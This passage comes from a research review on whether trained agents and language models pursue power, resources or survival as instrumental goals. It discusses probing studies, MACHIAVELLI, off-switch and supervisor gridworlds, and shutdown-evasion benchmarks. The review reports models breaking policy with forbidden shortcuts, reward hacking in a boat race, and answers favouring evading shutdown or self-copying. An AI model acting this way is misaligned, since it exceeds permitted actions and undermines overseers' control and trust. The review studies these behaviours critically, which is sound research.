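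*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) probed the network for chess concepts at many points during a million training steps, using positions from human games. Many of the concepts came from Stockfish's hand-written scoring function. Starting at about 32,000 steps, many of these concepts became easier to read from the network. Stockfish's overall score started to become readable after 16,000 steps, and its readability levelled off at about 128,000.

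Material, roughly the strength of the pieces each side has left, began to predict the network's estimate of the result at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the relative weights of the pieces were close to the values that beginners learn.

Before seeing these results, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik compared games between successive versions of the program. He thought that the version from 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely and that the one from 32,000 steps evaluated it well. By 64,000 steps, he thought, the program had improved mainly in king safety.

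A reward for results alone was therefore enough to teach the network that pieces and a safe king are useful, but that doesn't make either one a goal in its own right. Kramnik noticed that the version trained for 64,000 steps made long-term sacrifices of material to attack, and that the version trained for 32,000 steps underestimated these sacrifices. A program that valued pieces for their own sake should tend to keep them, so material looks more like a means to winning that the program gives up when something else works better. King safety resembles self-preservation, but avoiding checkmate was already part of the goal, as it was for the altered Stockfish.

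### Why readable does not mean pursued

A probe can succeed simply because the information is in the input. McGrath and colleagues could read each side's piece count from the network at every stage of training, including the start, because the count can be computed directly from the board position. To control for this, they and Bush and colleagues compared their probes with probes given only the input.

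A probe may also detect something that only accompanies the concept. McGrath and colleagues say their method measures correlation, not causation. They considered changing the activations, but warn that this could make them so unlike those seen in training that the network's later layers compute nonsense. The Sokoban and maze studies show that such edits can work, at least in smaller networks.

A network can encode information before the agent can act on it. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) tested AlphaZero on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. It used probes to find which concepts the network encoded, and test positions to check whether AlphaZero could use them to win. For the "bridge", a pair of stones that the opponent can't separate, the results suggest that the network encoded relevant information early but AlphaZero could not act on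 it until about 60% of the way through training. Even at the end of training, in a quarter of the tests for useless moves, AlphaZero played a move that could not affect the game.

Even information that an agent uses may not be a goal. A hider has to track ramps to steer around them. If an experimenter edited its activations so that a ramp seemed to be somewhere else and the hider changed course, this would show that it uses the ramp's position, but not that it is trying to keep the ramp from anyone. A more informative edit would leave the ramp unlocked but make it appear to the hider to be walled off from the seekers. By Ward and colleagues' criterion, a hider that locks ramps to keep seekers from using them should then leave this one alone, while a hider that locks any unlocked ramp should still lock it.

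### One agent, two proxies

The CoinRun results show that a network may not have a single goal. Langosco and colleagues examined their agent's policy and value function separately. In training, the coin was always beside a wall at the end of the level.

Across 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view, the value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In an analysis of which parts of the image raised the estimate, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. The value function had apparently learned to predict reward from the wall.

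The researchers then made the wall permeable. An agent that shared this proxy would stop at the wall or come back to it. Instead, the policy had learned to go right, and the agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it reached it, although the value estimate was highest just before the wall.

An agent's value estimate alone can be a misleading guide to its behaviour. A trained PPO agent chooses actions without using its value function, so its policy and value function can disagree without any immediate effect. In AlphaZero, value estimates and actions are more closely tied because the search uses the estimates to choose moves. A researcher who finds that a network assigns high value to keys, ramps or staying alive still has to check whether that value affects what the agent does.

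In other systems, a learned quantity does drive behaviour. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied agents that must reach one target state and receive no reward from the environment. They proved, under some assumptions, that such an agent seeks out states whose internal representations resemble the target's. When the agent searches a place without success, the representation of that place becomes less similar to the target's, so the agent moves on. Once it has found the target, the representations of states along the way become more similar to the target's. The agent explores as a means of reaching the target, but it doesn't need a separate representation of exploration as a subgoal.

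### Food, gold and survival

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that pursue resources closer to those on Bostrom's list. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a 96-by-96 gridworld with cows to eat, lakes to drink from and predators to avoid, and they see only the 9-by-11 area around them. After exploring a new arena, the agents returned by direct routes to places where they had found food, preferring those where they had seen more cows and met fewer predators.

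The researchers used linear probes to estimate an agent's position, relative to its starting point, as far as 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. They interpret this as evidence of memory and planning. It is weaker evidence than the Sokoban results because an agent that habitually walks the same paths also has a predictable future position, and the researchers do not report testing whether changing the activations changed where the agent went.

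The designers were also responsible for much of what the probes found, because they had trained the network to predict its own position as an additional task. Without that task, the ordinary reward was not enough to produce a map that the probes could read. The probes did no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas.

Nor was staying fed an unrewarded means. The reward at each step was

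0.1 × (1 + h + f + d + e)

where h, f, d and e stand for health, food, drink and energy. Each is 1 if the agent's level is above 5, about half the maximum, −1 if it is below, and 0 if it is exactly 5. An agent in good condition therefore earned 0.5 per step, and one that was low on everything lost 0.3. ForageWorld can show how an agent remembers where food is, but not whether it would come to value food for the sake of something else.

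Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked more directly for information about resources and survival. They trained small networks to predict future events from the memory of OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program. The networks predicted how much gold a hero would gain, how rich it was compared with its teammates, whether it would soon die and which enemy buildings the team would attack. They could often predict these attacks 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In a match against the world champions, they predicted an attack on a tower, then stopped predicting it when an enemy hero arrived to defend the tower.

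Raiman and colleagues read OpenAI Five's memory but did not edit it, so their results don't show that the program used the information they found there. Their decoders were also more flexible than linear probes and could have computed some of the predictions themselves instead of reading them from memory. And because gold, towers and deaths all counted towards the program's reward, training would have encouraged the network to track them anyway.

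None of these studies tested whether a network has a general representation of resources or survival that it uses across tasks. Most could not have, because the network had learned only one game. Researchers could test this by training one network on several games with different final goals and different useful objects, fitting a probe for "this object will be useful later" in one game, and applying it unchanged in another. If the probe worked in both games, and editing the same activations made the agent gather or ignore objects in both, the network would have something like the shared mechanism that an instrumental drive requires.

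## Language-model agents in gridworlds and text games

A language model comes close to being one network for many games, since it can attempt any game described in words. But it starts with much more knowledge than the agents discussed so far, because its developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. That text includes science fiction about machines that refuse to be switched off and research papers predicting that machines will do so. If a language model takes an unrewarded step, it may therefore have learned that step either from reward or from its pretraining text.

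### What the text teaches

People constantly devise schemes to deceive others or gain resources and power. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) point out that language models' training text describes many of these schemes, so a model could copy them as it copies other kinds of planning.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured how writing about AI in the training data affects a model. They pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For one model they filtered out documents about AI, about 9% of the text. For two others they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave badly or well. The models then answered 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. The bad option, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources, was always something that would help with many goals.

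| Pretraining text | Bad choices, questions related to the added documents | Bad choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Documents about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Nobody had yet trained these models by reward, so the differences come from the text they had read. Guessing would produce the bad choice half the time, so the 45% and 51% figures could partly reflect a small model's confusion, but guessing can't explain the drop to 9%. The effect also persisted after further training as an assistant. When prompted to behave well, the model that had read about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model that had read about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one after this training.

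These were answers to multiple-choice questions, and a model might act differently in a game. But they show that pretraining is a confound in any experiment in which researchers attribute a language model's behaviour to reward.

### Power in adventure stories

MACHIAVELLI, which Pan and colleagues published in 2023, was an early attempt to measure power-seeking in text games. It contains 134 choose-your-own-adventure stories with more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene the player picks from a list of actions, and labels record whether the choice involves deception, harm or a gain in power. Pan and colleagues used it to compare language models, agents trained to earn points in the stories, and a player that chose at random.

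In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on ten of the 30 test stories, choosing those that covered the labelled behaviours most fully. They trained a separate agent on each story for 50,000 steps. Their language model was Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, whereas Pan and colleagues had used GPT-4.

Power here means influence over the story's world. Unlike Turner and colleagues' POWER, it doesn't involve averaging over possible goals. The labels cover physical energy, money, influence on people's well-being and social influence, and an agent's score is

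Power = average over playthroughs of (E_physical + E_money + E_well-being + E_social)

where each E adds up one kind of power over all the scenes in a playthrough. Mujtaba and colleagues rescaled the results so that the random player scores 100.

| Player | Share of available points | Power | Ethical violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on points | 29.7% | 164 | 162 |
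| Trained on points, with a penalty for harm and power-seeking | 27.7% | 106 | 106 |
| Language model | 12.8% | 101 | 104 |
| Language model told to act ethically | 12.4% | 99 | 97 |

The agent trained only on points gained far more power than the random player. But the penalised agent kept 89% of the improvement in points and only 10% of the extra power. Gaining power therefore does help an agent score points in these stories, but not very much. Most of the power that the first agent gained seems to have been a by-product of how it played, which its reward did not discourage.

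Some of the difference could also come from how the score adds up. A player that gets further into a story sees more scenes, so it can collect more power and commit more violations even if it chooses the same way in each scene. Where a story awards points for becoming rich or influential, power is part of the goal, as gold was for OpenAI Five. Separating these explanations would require versions of the same story in which power no longer led to points.

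The language model barely beat the random player on points, so its low power score isn't evidence of restraint. A model that played so poorly could hardly have sought power as a way to score points.

Later work has mostly used MACHIAVELLI to test methods for steering or analysing agents. Mujtaba and colleagues combined a trained agent's choices with those of classifiers that recognise harmful actions, one kind of harm at a time. With equal weight on each, the agent's power score fell to 96, but it kept only about a fifth of its improvement in points over random play. Penalising harm during training had reduced points much less, probably because the agent could then learn other ways through the story. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) uses the stories to test a method for estimating what a small language model would have chosen in different circumstances.

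With better players, another difficulty would be telling strategic action from attempts to find out what a game allows. *TALES* (2025), a collection of text-adventure games for language models, notes that this is hard without assumptions about what the model already knows.

### The safety gridworlds in text

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted nine safety gridworlds into text, including Leike and colleagues' off-switch task. They tested four models without training them on the tasks. The prompt showed a grid drawn in characters, the model's own symbol and the available moves. It didn't explain the goal or the rewards, partly to avoid reminding the models of tasks they might have read about.

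In the off-switch task, the visible score is the ordinary reward and the hidden score counts only episodes in which the agent wasn't interrupted:

| Model | Visible score | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −46.6 | −45.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | −33.4 | −17.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −8.9 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | −1.6 | 41.3 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking's hidden score is almost 42, the score for walking directly to the goal. However, its written reasoning shows that it mistook the letter I, which marks the halting tile, for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile and, once halted, concluded that the item "must have been picked up". In this version, which stops after 50 steps, an agent that always took the direct route would average about −4 on the visible score, so the model's −1.6 is about what one would expect.

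Rainbow had also ignored the halt without regard for the switch's purpose, but it did so because of its learning rule, whereas the language model misread the map. At the other end of the table, GPT-4.1-mini lost nearly 50 points per episode on average, which means it hardly ever reached the goal. None of the four models came near the 38 points that the detour by the button would reliably have earned. The task therefore provides little evidence about whether these models would disable an off-switch they understood.

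A gap between the two scores can also mislead. In another task, the visible score deducts points for a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, while the hidden score deducts them every time. GPT-5-mini scored 28.1 on the visible measure and 13.4 on the hidden one, but all four models preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there. The gap therefore doesn't show that a model waits for the supervisor to leave, since a model that ignores the supervisor would produce one too.

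Çağatan and Zhao also trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to raise the visible score on four of the nine tasks. These did not include the off-switch task, so the results do not show whether reward would teach a language model to press the button, as it taught the A2C agent.

On the supervisor task, the largest model started at −62.5 on both scores. It had reached about 40 on the visible score and 25 on the hidden one when the researchers stopped its run early to save computing costs. In a boat race, where the designers want full laps but reward the agent for entering certain tiles in the right direction, the two larger models learned to go back and forth over one tile. They reached about 22 on the visible score and about 0 on the hidden one, on which completing laps could have earned nearly 50. In both tasks, reward training raised both scores but raised the visible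 one more.

Çağatan and Zhao argue that the models settle on a behaviour too early because they start out competent. A language model can read the grid and head for the nearest source of reward at once, and training then strengthens that behaviour before the model has tried anything better. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this, and giving the model a longer record of its own moves didn't help. If the off-switch grid works the same way, a language model trained there might never find the button that networks moving at random find by chance.

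The clearest learned response to the end of an episode was to hasten it, the opposite of self-preservation. On an island surrounded by water, most of the smaller models walked straight into the water, which ends the episode. They appear to have misidentified the water as the goal. An agent loses a point for each step, so it loses fewer points by ending the episode quickly than by wandering until time runs out, and training reinforced this error.

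### When a shortcut helps

Neither the stories nor the grids include a matched version in which a step is available but useless. *Instrumental Choices* does. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran ten models through its seven computing tasks under eight conditions, three times each, which makes 210 runs per condition. In the baseline condition, a policy forbids the shortcut, but the shortcut would help and the official procedure also works. The percentages they report correspond to the following changes in the number of runs with a shortcut:

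| Condition | Compared with | Change, out of 210 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Official procedure cannot succeed | Baseline | +33 |
| Shortcut permitted | Baseline | +13 |
| Policy vague about the shortcut | Baseline | +10 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | Shortcut permitted and useful | −16 |

The models responded much more to what the shortcut would achieve than to how urgent the request sounded. Neither telling them that the task was critical nor adding a threat to someone's survival or future had a comparable effect.

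The drop of 16 runs is the best evidence that usefulness mattered, because the models were allowed to take the shortcut in both conditions. It also means that at least 16 of the 86 shortcuts in the whole experiment broke no rule, so the overall rate of 5.1% is higher than the rate of rule-breaking.

The shortcuts were concentrated in a few models and tasks. Two Gemini models took shortcuts in about 17% of their runs and accounted for two thirds of all cases. The other eight models averaged 2.2%, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, took none. Three of the seven tasks produced 85% of the cases. These tasks involved a budget shortfall, a software release interrupted by maintenance, and an analysis on a machine due to be shut down. The budget and the machine resemble the resources and survival on Bostrom's list, but a drive towards resources or survival should also have produced more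 cases in the other tasks.

In a smaller follow-up, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave the two Gemini models the same three tasks with the official procedure blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Three changes each reduced this to 4: a reminder of the policy, a specific rule in the prompt, and an approved way to report that the work was blocked, which also counted as finishing the task. The numbers are small, but the results suggest that the original design encouraged shortcuts partly by leaving the models no other way to succeed.

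*Beyond Mimicry* (2025) reports a result less favourable to the instrumental explanation. In its text game, models chose between gaining points and avoiding consequences such as more oversight or restricted capabilities. If the explanation holds, these consequences should matter less in the last round, when no play remains for them to affect. Most models did not respond that way. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices stayed much the same, and Claude models' choices shifted in the opposite direction.

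The GPT-5 results partly support an instrumental explanation, because the effect of restricted capabilities on its choices was no longer statistically significant in the last round. But the estimated effect only shrank from −0.20 to −0.16, which is weak evidence. An aversion learned from text or safety training could also persist in the last round, as a proxy goal does.

### Comparing models by how they were trained

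*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, by He and colleagues (2025), examines whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written scenarios in six categories, including evading shutdown, running copies of itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. The model writes what it would do, and a second model judges whether the answer shows instrumental convergence. The score is the share of written answers judged to show it, and no environment rewards the model for giving them.

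The prompts elicit much of this writing. In one, the model is organising a climate conference that some influential sceptics plan to attend, and it must list its planned actions, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". The rate of instrumental labels also varies widely between scenario categories. In a separate implementation, UK Government BEIS's *InstrumentalEval*, GPT-4o received the label on 95% of the shutdown scenarios and on none of those about deception.

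Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, found that adding a short passage to the end of each prompt strongly affected how often models gave answers showing instrumental convergence. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters gave such answers 82% of the time when the passage stressed finishing the task without interruption, and 3% of the time when it demanded openness and compliance with shutdown. Before any training as an assistant, the same model's rates were 60% and 25%, so pretraining alone was enough to produce many such answers.

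Summerfield and colleagues compare research of this kind with attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting its signs. Summerfield and colleagues ask for control conditions that would expose similar cues in work on language models.

Even with perfect prompts, comparing released models could not isolate the effect of outcome training, because the models also differ in pretraining text, size, instructions and safety training. Many models that aren't described as products of reinforcement learning have also had some, based on people's ratings of their answers. A fair comparison would test one model at different stages of its training.

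*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* does this with OLMo-3-7B-Think, whose developers released checkpoints from successive training stages. The model learned first from worked examples, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and after that from rewards for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding.

| Stage | Answers labelled instrumental |
|---|---|
| After worked examples | 25.0% |
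| After pairs of answers | 38.2% |
| Reward training, step 175 | 34.2% |
| Reward training, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reward training, step 275 | 38.2% |
| Reward training, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The study describes an early rise followed by a decline, but most of the rise came before the reward training began. The peak at step 200 comes from a single checkpoint, with lower rates on either side, and a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of that checkpoint's answers. The decline is better supported because it continued over several checkpoints and the judges agreed on 88% of the final model's answers. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% after worked examples to 22.4% at the end.

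The researchers cut every answer off at 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), which could exaggerate the decline. Models often reason at greater length after this kind of training, so the limit may have removed more from the later copies' answers.

This comparison holds the pretraining text and the scenarios fixed, which comparisons between companies' models can't do. But a correct answer in mathematics doesn't depend on having more resources or avoiding shutdown, so the falling rate doesn't indicate what a language model would learn from an outcome reward in a task where those things helped.
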